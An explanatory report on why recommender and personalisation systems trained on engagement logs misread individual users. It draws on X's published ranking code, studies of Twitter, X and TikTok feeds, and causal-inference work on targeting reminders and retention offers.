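# How personalisation systems that learn from behavioural correlations fail when they model individual users

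## What does a personalisation system learn about a person?

A personalisation system is software that chooses what to show, send or say to a person, using data about that person and others. Familiar examples are social media feeds, online shops, streaming services, targeted messages and chatbots with memory. Most of the research concerns recommender systems, which pick items such as posts, films or products. Nearly all of them are built around a correlational predictor, a model fitted to patterns in recorded behaviour without establishing what causes that behaviour.

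The recorded behaviour is mostly engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Companies have a lot of this data because people produce it just by using the service. Stated preferences, which are what people say they want or value when asked, usually make up a much smaller part of the record.

### From one log to the next

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The fullest release, in August 2026, included the weights that X gives to different reactions. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, outside specialists reviewed the code before its release, and X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The basic design is common. After Twitter released an earlier version in 2023, the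 Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan concluded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, that it was a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use.

According to X's documentation (2026), when someone opens the app, the software first fetches what they recently liked, replied to and shared, plus the list of accounts they follow. These are logged data, which record exposure (the items a person was shown) and reactions from when an earlier version of the system was choosing what to show.

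The system then selects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. To find posts by strangers, the system uses one neural network to turn the person's history into a list of numbers and another to turn every post into a list of the same length. It multiplies each post's list by the person's, entry by entry, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

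A ranking model now estimates how this person would react to each remaining post, and the software combines the estimates into a score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, reports that a few thousand candidates enter, 50 remain after scoring, and 35 reach the screen. The other 15 are spares in case the final visibility checks remove something. A few hand-set rules also adjust the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, for instance, and a stranger's post keeps 75%.

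The person scrolls, likes one post, replies to another and ignores the rest. The system logs these reactions and uses them in the next round of training, which creates a feedback loop between what it shows and what it learns. It gets no reaction to the thousands of candidate posts it didn't show, so nobody knows whether the person would have preferred some of them.

A personalisation system's behaviour depends more on the log of user behaviour it is trained on than on the algorithm. Narayanan pointed out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave much more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data.

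### A person as a row of numbers

How does a model predict a reaction it has never seen? The classic answer is matrix factorisation, which became prominent through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, wrote that the competition had shown it to be superior to the older nearest-neighbour methods, which look directly for similar users or similar items. The starting point is a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film. In the Netflix data, as Leskovec and Ghashami (2022) note in their Stanford lecture slides, the table had 480,000 rows and 17,700 columns. Nearly all of its cells are empty, since nobody rates more than a sliver of the catalogue. The task is to fill the gaps:

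predicted rating = *μ* + *b*<sub>u</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>u</sub> · *q*<sub>i</sub>

Here *μ* is the overall mean rating. The user offset *b*<sub>u</sub> measures how generous or harsh this user is compared with that mean, and the item offset *b*<sub>i</sub> measures how well liked the item is. The last term, the product of the user vector *p*<sub>u</sub> and the item vector *q*<sub>i</sub>, is the personal part. Both vectors are short lists of numbers, and their product is large when the lists match.

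In Leskovec and Ghashami's slides, the average film is rated 3.7 stars and *The Sixth Sense* is rated 0.5 stars above average. For an invented user who rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people do, the first three terms of the prediction give 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. If the user's vector is (1.0, −0.5) and the film's is (0.8, 0.4), both also invented, their dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, which raises the prediction to 4.5 stars.

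Training adjusts all the offsets and vectors until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the recorded ones, with a penalty on large values to keep the model from memorising the table. No one decides beforehand what the first or second number in a vector should stand for. An analyst may look at the results and label one of these numbers "gore" or "sentimentality", but the label is a guess.

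The model stores a person's position relative to items, rather than anything resembling a description of the person, and other people's ratings largely determine where those items lie. Someone who has rated five films gets predictions for thousands more because other people with overlapping ratings have rated those films. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in their survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, stress that the user vector, which encodes this position, generally entangles the different factors behind a person's choices. For example, choosing one film for its director and another because it was short enough for a weeknight changes the same few numbers.

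### Many predictions, one score

A star rating is a single outcome. A feed has to deal with many possible reactions at once, and the usual solution is a weighted sum. The model estimates the probability of each action, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, and the total decides the order:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X's documentation from May 2026 lists 15 predicted actions, including liking, replying, following the author, muting and reporting. The August code has about sixty predictions, by JOPR's count. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, gives the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, and 20 for copying the post's link. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights, from −31.2 for blocking the author to −234 for reporting the post.

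In this example, two posts compete for one person's attention. Post A is a pretty photograph, and post B is a practical guide to a tax form. The weights below are X's from August, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Adds to A | Probability, post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
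| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **0.17** | | **0.28** |

The person is more than three times as likely to like the photograph, but the guide still ranks higher because there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that they will copy its link. If the model also gives the guide a one-in-two-thousand chance of being reported, and the photograph none, B falls by 0.0005 × 234 = 0.117 to about 0.16, just below A.

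X's weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct some readers who, after the August release, had divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a huge weight they would hardly change the score. In the example, if a report were a thousandth as likely as a like, which is more typical, it would lower post B's score by only about 0.014, and post B would still rank ahead.

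People at the company set these weights and change them often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code from December 2026, gives the weight of a like as 0.708 and shows the weight of "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps. A feed therefore reflects both a prediction about the person and the company's decision about which reactions count. Two platforms could make identical predictions about someone and still show them quite different feeds. Whether any set of weights on engagement captures what people want is a separate question.

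### Sequence models and chatbots

In plain matrix factorisation, a person's vector doesn't change until the next training run. A sequence model instead bases its predictions on the person's recent actions, in order, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. X's ranking model is a sequence model, a transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) adapted from the company's chatbot, Grok. JOPR found that the retrieval stage still combines recent history with a stored vector for each user, so a burst of unusual activity changes the candidates without erasing the influence of earlier behaviour.

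Chatbots with stored user profiles typically keep notes in ordinary language, such as "vegetarian" or "is preparing for a job interview", and add them to the text that the model reads before it answers. The model stays the same for every user. A person can read and correct these notes, unlike a vector. But the notes are still inferences from past behaviour, and the model uses patterns in other people's writing to predict what a vegetarian preparing for an interview would like to hear.

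### What the logs can and cannot establish

A correlational model fitted to logs estimates how people react to an item when the logs record that they saw it. The system needs an estimate of how a particular person would react if it chose to show them the item. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the difference between observing that an exposure happened and making it happen. The two reactions can differ because exposure in the logs isn't random. People search for things they expect to enjoy, and earlier versions of the system showed them things it predicted they would enjoy.

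In symbols, let *a* = 1 if a person saw an item and *a* = 0 if not, and let *r*(1) be the rating the person would give if the system showed it. The logs contain *r*(1) only where *a* = 1. If people mostly see what they like, then

P(*r*(1) is high | *a* = 1) > P(*r*(1) is high | *a* = 0),

and a model that extends the logged pattern to unseen items will predict ratings that are too high. The problem would disappear if exposure were independent of *r*(1), as it would be if the platform showed items at random.

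Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with four film viewers. Two love horror and hate romance, and two love romance and hate horror. Each has rated only films in their favourite genre, so every rating in the log is a five. A model that predicts five for every person and every film fits this log perfectly, but it will recommend a romance to a horror fan. Real logs are less extreme, since platforms also record what people scroll past or mute, but the example shows that a model can fit the recorded ratings perfectly without capturing anything about anyone's taste.

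A confounder is a factor that influences both what a person is shown and how they react to it. Popularity is a common one. Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation*, describe a woman who watches an action film to the end. The platform treats this as evidence that she likes action films and recommends more, but she watched because the film was popular. Popularity can also make a platform more likely to show a film, so the log fills up with records of people finishing hits. The model may predict well for the next hit, but it will go wrong on a little-known action film, which lacks the popularity that made her watch the first one.

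Few large systems are purely correlational, though. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note that platforms routinely run controlled experiments that give different groups of users different versions of the recommender. Many systems also explore, which means showing some items to learn about them. If a post has fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, X's August code can lift it to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed.

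These practices do break the circle in places, but they may reveal little about an individual. Such experiments compare averages across large groups, usually on engagement, and a version that wins on average can still misjudge many people in the group. X's exploration slot mostly yields information about new posts, and the choice of post isn't random, because the software picks from candidates it has already selected for that viewer.

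### Which failures, and what counts as evidence

The failures researchers have documented follow from this design. A system can promote engagement that people don't endorse, learn from data it has shaped, and shift what it shows or what people think. It can also describe a person wrongly because the pattern it relies on came from other people or another occasion.

The evidence for these failures varies considerably in strength. Field experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether a system changes people. Researchers assign real users at random to different versions of a feed, so a later difference between the groups comes from the feed and not from the sort of person who chose it. Pappalardo and colleagues, who reviewed 144 studies, point out that even with random assignment, users interact, and those in the comparison group still see what the treated users post and share. The results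 may also not apply to other groups of people, and outsiders seldom get the access they need to run such experiments.

The next kind of evidence is the audit, in which researchers record what a platform recommends, often by running automated accounts that follow a script (sock puppets). An audit can be as good as a field experiment for finding out what a platform shows in response to given behaviour, but it can't establish that anyone's opinions or tastes changed, because no person was reading. A scripted account may also click in ways that few people do. Studies of real users' logs avoid this second problem, but without random assignment they are subject to confounders like the popular action film.

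Simulations rank lower as evidence because the researcher invents the users as well as the recommender. The researcher can simulate years of interaction in an afternoon and change one setting at a time, but the result shows only that a mechanism could produce an outcome, given the assumptions about how people respond. Theory is the furthest from any actual platform. A proof shows what must follow from its premises and which premise the result depends on, but someone still has to check whether real users and systems satisfy those premises. Agreement between a simulation and a proof may be weaker support than it looks, because both often rest on the same assumption about how people react to what they see.

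## Do people want more of what they engage with?

X's ranking software gives a post points for every like, reply and copied link that the model predicts. The reasoning is that people's actions reveal what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. This is a reasonable starting point, since someone who finishes every cookery video and skips every football clip probably prefers cookery. But people also do things they would rather not, and the engagement log records those actions in the same way.

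### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell the two cases apart by watching how fast the bowl empties.

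Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without really deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self takes control and can leave. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. It gets no value from anything the user consumes after that. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The reflective self looks ahead, and it decides whether to open the app.

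These rules give two formulas for an average visit:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the first formula, 1/(1 − *q*) is the number of items the user wanted, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number they consumed after they'd had enough. The table uses invented numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
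|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures session length would count both the worthwhile feed and the compulsive one as successes, since each nearly doubles it. But the user's welfare doubles with the worthwhile feed and falls almost to zero with the compulsive one. In the last row, a visit would run to 29 items and leave the user 9 units worse off, so the reflective self chooses not to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as quitting "cold turkey", and it means that engagement is highest just before people leave.

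Engagement can still be a useful measure in the model. If *p* is zero, longer sessions mean happier users, and some changes to a feed raise both engagement and welfare. But a controlled experiment on session length can't show whether a change that lengthens sessions also raises welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so advertising doesn't explain the problem. They also treat the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants, a premise that someone could reject.

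### Holding back in order to steer

People who realise that a feed learns from them may start to behave differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it takes for such a person to steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. In one example, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose absorbing songs distract them. Their reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive self determines how long they listen. If they always accept, the algorithm learns that they listen to the singer longest and goes on recommending those songs. To change that, they have to turn down songs they would have enjoyed.

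Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to this person and the singer is worth 8. Refusing the singer costs 8 now and gains 2 on every later recommendation, provided the algorithm changes course. When other users' tastes make the singer the default, refusing pays only for someone who plans far enough ahead:

planning horizon > *r*<sub>b</sub>/(*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations

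Here *r*<sub>b</sub> is the value of the calm music and *r*<sub>a</sub> the value of the singer. If the singer were worth 9.5, the person would have to look 20 recommendations ahead. People who don't look that far give in, and the algorithm steers them. A button for registering disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the person twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button takes 1 off the value they get, they have to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5, because they can send the signal and still listen some of the time.

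In this model, engagement is an unreliable sign of what users like, because they may refuse a song they like as well as play one they don't. The analysis extends to chatbots, where approval such as a thumbs-up takes the place of listening time. It probably makes steering look easier than it is, because Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already models every type of user's strategy correctly.

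Liking videos on TikTok seems to steer the feed less well than many users believe. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, compared the videos that people saw just before and just after they liked or shared one. If a like changed the feed at once, the later videos should have resembled the liked one more closely than the earlier videos did, but they resembled it slightly less. The comparison covers only the next 100 videos, about a third of what an average participant saw in a day, so a slower effect could still exist.

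### Twitter's choices and users' answers

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied how often a real feed behaves like the compulsive one in the table. In February 2023, they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of each person's personalised timeline, covering the screen while it did so. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all of these tweets, about twenty, in random order.

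The chronological list controls for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both lists, so only the difference between the lists is attributed to the algorithm. For every tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and reported how the tweet made them feel about their own political out-group.

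Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, based on how widely the ratings of chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. The personalised tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to a political out-group, both by 0.24, and readers thought worse of their own out-group after reading them, by 0.17. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry on the personalised timeline, because they thought good moods would bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier (0.12), but their anger increased more (0.27).

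Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that the personalised timeline made people spend more time on the site. In the study, users said they wanted the algorithm's selection only slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06, and wanted its political tweets less than the chronological timeline's, by 0.18. These answers are less damning than summaries of the study sometimes suggest.

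The researchers then built a third timeline for each person out of the same twenty or so tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

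That side effect may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostility fell sharply and the share of like-minded tweets did not rise. They also point to research on Facebook, which found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, may also have contained few civil posts from the other side to promote.

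The study has other limits. It covered only one point in time, and participants were asked to read every tweet when they would normally scroll past many. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. None of these limits obviously explains a gap that appears only in political tweets.

### Replies and values on X

People often reply to a post because they object to it. If the ranking software treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show these people more posts they object to. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party.

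Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements and used it to label the values expressed in posts. They compared rankings of the values using a correlation, where 1 means that two rankings have the same order and −1 means that they have opposite orders.

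Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The ones X chose from these posts for the "For You" feed tended to conflict with people's values, at −0.15. X tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone. The figures by party and for people's own reactions follow.

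| Correlation with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts people reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well, but replies don't. Although replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. In X's August 2026 weights, a reply counted ten times as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts.

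The evidence for the gap is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The data on personal reactions cover 961 events from 149 people. If the 6.8% applies to those events, the argument about replies rests on about 65 of them. Nobody changed the weight on replies to measure the effect, and the researchers call for a causal test. They also estimated which values X promotes by pooling posts from everyone's feeds, so the correlations compare each person's values with X's average behaviour. A negative correlation for Democrats therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was wrong about any particular Democrat.

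The likes and reposts in the table suggest that users engage less with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, says the opposite.

X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded in a post in August 2026. Bier confirmed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to provoke), and that angry replies were causing people to see more of it. But Bier wrote that this was "no longer true", because in July X had given the predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

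Bier and the researchers can both be right, because the study's data come from 2024. Bier's account supports the proposed mechanism, and Bier could see the internal data. The claimed reduction is harder to assess, because Bier published no figures and didn't explain how X counts ragebait. In Mick's reading of the December 2026 code, a reply between people who follow each other is still worth 20 points, against 0.708 for a like. X has also added labels for posts that fish for replies. A labelled post is supposed to get no points for replies, but Mick couldn't confirm from the public code that this rule was already in force.

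### Taking the toxic posts away

To establish that provocative posts cause engagement, researchers have to remove them from feeds, because observation alone can't show it. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a fourth economist did this in a field experiment, which the fourth describes in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The extension scored each text from 0 to 1 and hid those scoring 0.2 or higher, meaning that at least two in ten readers were predicted to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

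People who saw less toxicity spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and they saw and clicked fewer ads there. They spent some of the time they saved on other platforms, such as Reddit. Engagement across all three platforms fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations on a combined index, with the largest drop on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. The users' own posts also became less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they had written.

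Meanwhile, the platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic material for these users as before, even after six weeks in which the users could hardly react to such posts.

This is the strongest causal evidence that unpleasant content holds people's attention, and it shows what a platform stands to lose by removing it. But the drop in time spent on Facebook doesn't show whether users were better off, so the economists ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. They varied the toxicity of posts and recorded whether participants clicked to see the comments and how much money they wanted for reading similar posts in a later task. Toxic posts made people 18% more likely to click. The effect on the amount they asked for was mixed, with some toxic posts leaving people worse off and others not. Because clicks rose anyway, they were a poor guide to which posts people would pay to avoid.

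### What watch time measures

Unlike a reply, watch time takes no effort, since a person on TikTok produces it just by not swiping. It's also the most plentiful signal a video platform has. The TikTok study by Masood and colleagues gives some idea of how closely watch time follows interest. A hundred people donated their viewing histories, and the researchers used a model that processes video and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 topics. They inferred how long someone watched a video from the gap before the next one started, and excluded gaps of more than three times the video's length in case the person had walked away.

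On a typical day, TikTok users spent about half their watch time on five topics. The next day, about four of the five were different. Over six months, the median user's top five topics took up only 21% of watch time. People's interests may change daily, or watch time may also reflect many other things, such as mood, tiredness, or what the app happened to show that day. The viewing histories can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers assumed that people watch more of what interests them.

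In a smaller part of the study, 68 users browsed their own feeds in ten-minute sessions and then rated them. They rated content quality slightly higher when a session differed more from their viewing history, which is some evidence against the idea that people want more of the same. The result is weak, though, and the viewing history was everything TikTok had shown them, including videos they had swiped away.

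In other sessions the researchers secretly hid some of the videos. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference, but hiding 30% lowered online participants' ratings of their own engagement from 5.26 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale. The researchers chose the hidden videos at random, so the remaining ones were no worse on average. If the order of videos affects how absorbing a session is, the time someone spends on a video may partly reflect what came before it.

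The researchers also tried to predict whether a person would watch more than 10% of a given video, or six seconds of a one-minute clip. Their best model was right about 70% of the time. TikTok has much more data and presumably does better. But even a perfect prediction of watch time wouldn't show whether the person was glad to have watched, and the researchers didn't ask participants that about individual videos.

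### Are stated preferences any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys, with some reason. Survey respondents lose nothing by answering inaccurately, they may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and people like to think of themselves as readers of serious journalism. If engagement differs from stated preference only because people describe themselves too favourably, then changing feeds to match what people say they want would make the feeds worse.

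The objection is strongest against the study of values. Someone can care about tolerance in general without wanting to see posts about it, and may open X to keep an eye on opponents. Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably care about seeing a diverse set of content, which may not be one of the 19 values, and that a feed matched to stated values could become an echo chamber. The choice of measure matters a great deal in practice. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked feeds by the values users selected, and the new order had almost nothing in common with the engagement order.

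*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) addresses the objection directly with an experiment. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on the actual preferences and another on the ideal ones, then recommended an article to each of 6,488 new participants. For instance, the recommender trained on ideal preferences favoured personal finance tips, while the other favoured a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

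The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles. Of those offered the ideal recommendation, 40% chose to read it, compared with 52% of those offered the actual one. Everyone then had to read their recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings include people who had not chosen to read it. On seven-point scales, the ideal group enjoyed the reading less (3.52 against 4.02) but felt more strongly that it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20) and that their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

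The article's appeal didn't wear off once people had to read it, which suggests that ideal preferences aren't pure self-flattery. But the test covered one article, the payment was hypothetical, and people tend to say they are "better off" for reading what they think they ought to read. Someone who enjoys reading about the paternity scandal after a long day has also got something they wanted, and a recommender shouldn't treat that enjoyment as a mistake to correct. The experiment supports giving ideal preferences some weight, but it is weak grounds for ignoring other preferences.

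The Twitter answers seem less idealised than we would expect if the objection were right. Milli and colleagues asked about specific tweets rather than aspirations, and participants who wanted to appear open-minded could have asked for more from the other side, but they asked for less. Some evidence from inside the companies also suggests that such answers predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that ranking partly by survey answers about individual posts can make users more likely to keep coming back.

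## Does predicting behaviour show what a recommendation will change?

A platform that has chosen a goal, such as watch time or good survey answers, still has to decide whom to message or which title to put at the top of the screen. It usually decides by predicting what people will do. But someone who is likely to watch a film may have been about to search for it anyway, in which case the platform records a successful recommendation even though it didn't change what the person watched.

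### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Let Y(1) be what a person does if the system acts, for example by sending a reminder, and Y(0) what the same person does if it doesn't. The individual treatment effect is the difference:

individual treatment effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

If Y is 1 when someone renews a subscription and 0 when they don't, the effect is 1 for a person the reminder persuades, 0 for a person who would do the same either way, and −1 for a person it puts off. We can't observe this effect for any individual, because each person either gets the reminder or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call this by its standard name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

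Researchers can estimate the average effect among people who look alike in the records. With *X* standing for the recorded characteristics and E for an average, this is

τ(*x*) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | *X* = *x*]

If a coin flip decides who gets the reminder, we can estimate τ(*x*) by taking people with the same characteristics and subtracting the rate of action among those who weren't reminded from the rate among those who were. The result is an average, so an effect of 8 percentage points could mean that the reminder persuades 8 people in 100 and doesn't change what the rest do, or that it persuades 20 and deters 12.

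In the following invented example, an organisation can afford to remind 100 people and has three groups to choose from.

| Group | Act without a reminder | Act with a reminder | Extra actions per 100 reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 10% | 11% | 1 |
| Undecided | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| Likely | 90% | 91% | 1 |

A model fitted to past behaviour could predict the first column of percentages perfectly. An organisation worried about people falling behind would then remind the unlikely group, and one looking for good prospects would remind the likely group. Each would gain one extra action, whereas reminding the undecided group would have gained eight. An organisation might not notice this mistake if it judged the campaign by how many reminded people acted, because the likely group would look best, with 91 out of 100.

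### Reminders for student aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested rules like these on real data. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, ran experiments with more than 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed by February. All of them got the college's usual emails, and a randomly chosen group also got emails and texts urging them to file by the priority deadline at the end of June. These reminders raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%.

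The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had reminded only half of the students. The original random assignment let them answer this without a new experiment. For any rule for choosing that half, they could look at the selected students who had received reminders and the unselected students who had not. They built each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had used every tenth as a test.

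Two of the rules used only a prediction of how likely each student was to file without a reminder. One started with the students least likely to file, and the other with those most likely to. A third rule used a causal forest, a collection of 3,000 decision trees, to estimate how much a reminder would change each student's chance of filing. Each tree splits the students into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible. To estimate the effect for one student, the forest takes the students who most often land in the same group as that student, and subtracts the filing rate of those who weren't reminded from the rate of those who were.

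The last rule was a hybrid. It took the plain prediction, *p*, and assumed that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds of filing:

log-odds with a reminder = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β

This makes the effect largest for people whose starting chance is near 50%. For example, a β that raises a 50% chance to 58% raises a 10% chance only to about 13% and a 90% chance to about 93%.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
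|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effect, by causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect, by the hybrid | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed least likely to file first would have worked less well than choosing students at random. It would have raised on-time filing from 36.5% to only about 38.5%, against 41.2% with the causal forest. The less likely half of students accounted for under a third of the total gain, so starting with the most likely students would have done about as well as the forest. Athey and colleagues think the reminder was a weak push that worked on students who were already close to filing. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders started also responded less.

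The least-likely-first rule wasted reminders, but the researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off. Texts are also cheap enough to send to everyone, so the researchers concede that targeting has limited practical value here. A university might still want to focus on students who are unlikely to file, for fairness, but the experiment suggests that those students need a different kind of help.

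Before the experiment, there were sensible arguments for starting at either end. The predictions themselves gave no hint about which end was right.

### Customers about to leave

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, had already raised the problem in marketing. Companies commonly predict which customers are about to leave and send them an offer to stay. In the notation above, they rank people by an estimate of Y(0) without estimating the offer's effect. Ascarza proposed ranking customers by "lift", which the American Marketing Association (2019) described as how favourably they respond to efforts to keep them. According to Athey and colleagues, Ascarza found that targeting by predicted risk did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effects. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two later field experiments in which campaigns that ranked customers by the profit an offer would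 add were significantly more profitable than those using competing models.

Offers can also backfire. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes a large field experiment in which a company encouraged some customers to switch to the pricing plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. Even recommending a plan that perfectly suits someone's usage could have this effect, perhaps because it prompts them to think about what they are paying and look elsewhere.

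### When a plain prediction does better

Most companies still target by predicted outcomes, and Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that this is often defensible. A company choosing whom to target doesn't need to know the exact size of anyone's treatment effect. If an offer pays for itself whenever it raises the chance of a purchase by at least 1 percentage point, a company that mistakes a 5-point effect for a 15-point effect would send the offer either way.

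Effects are also much harder to estimate than outcomes, because an effect is the difference between two outcomes and its estimate includes the noise in both. Suppose a pilot study for the invented example covered 100 reminded and 100 unreminded people from the undecided group. The standard error of the estimated effect, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 7 points, almost as large as the 8-point effect. The same pilot would easily be large enough to distinguish a group in which 10% act from one in which 50% do. Real targeting models divide people much more finely, leaving even fewer in each group.

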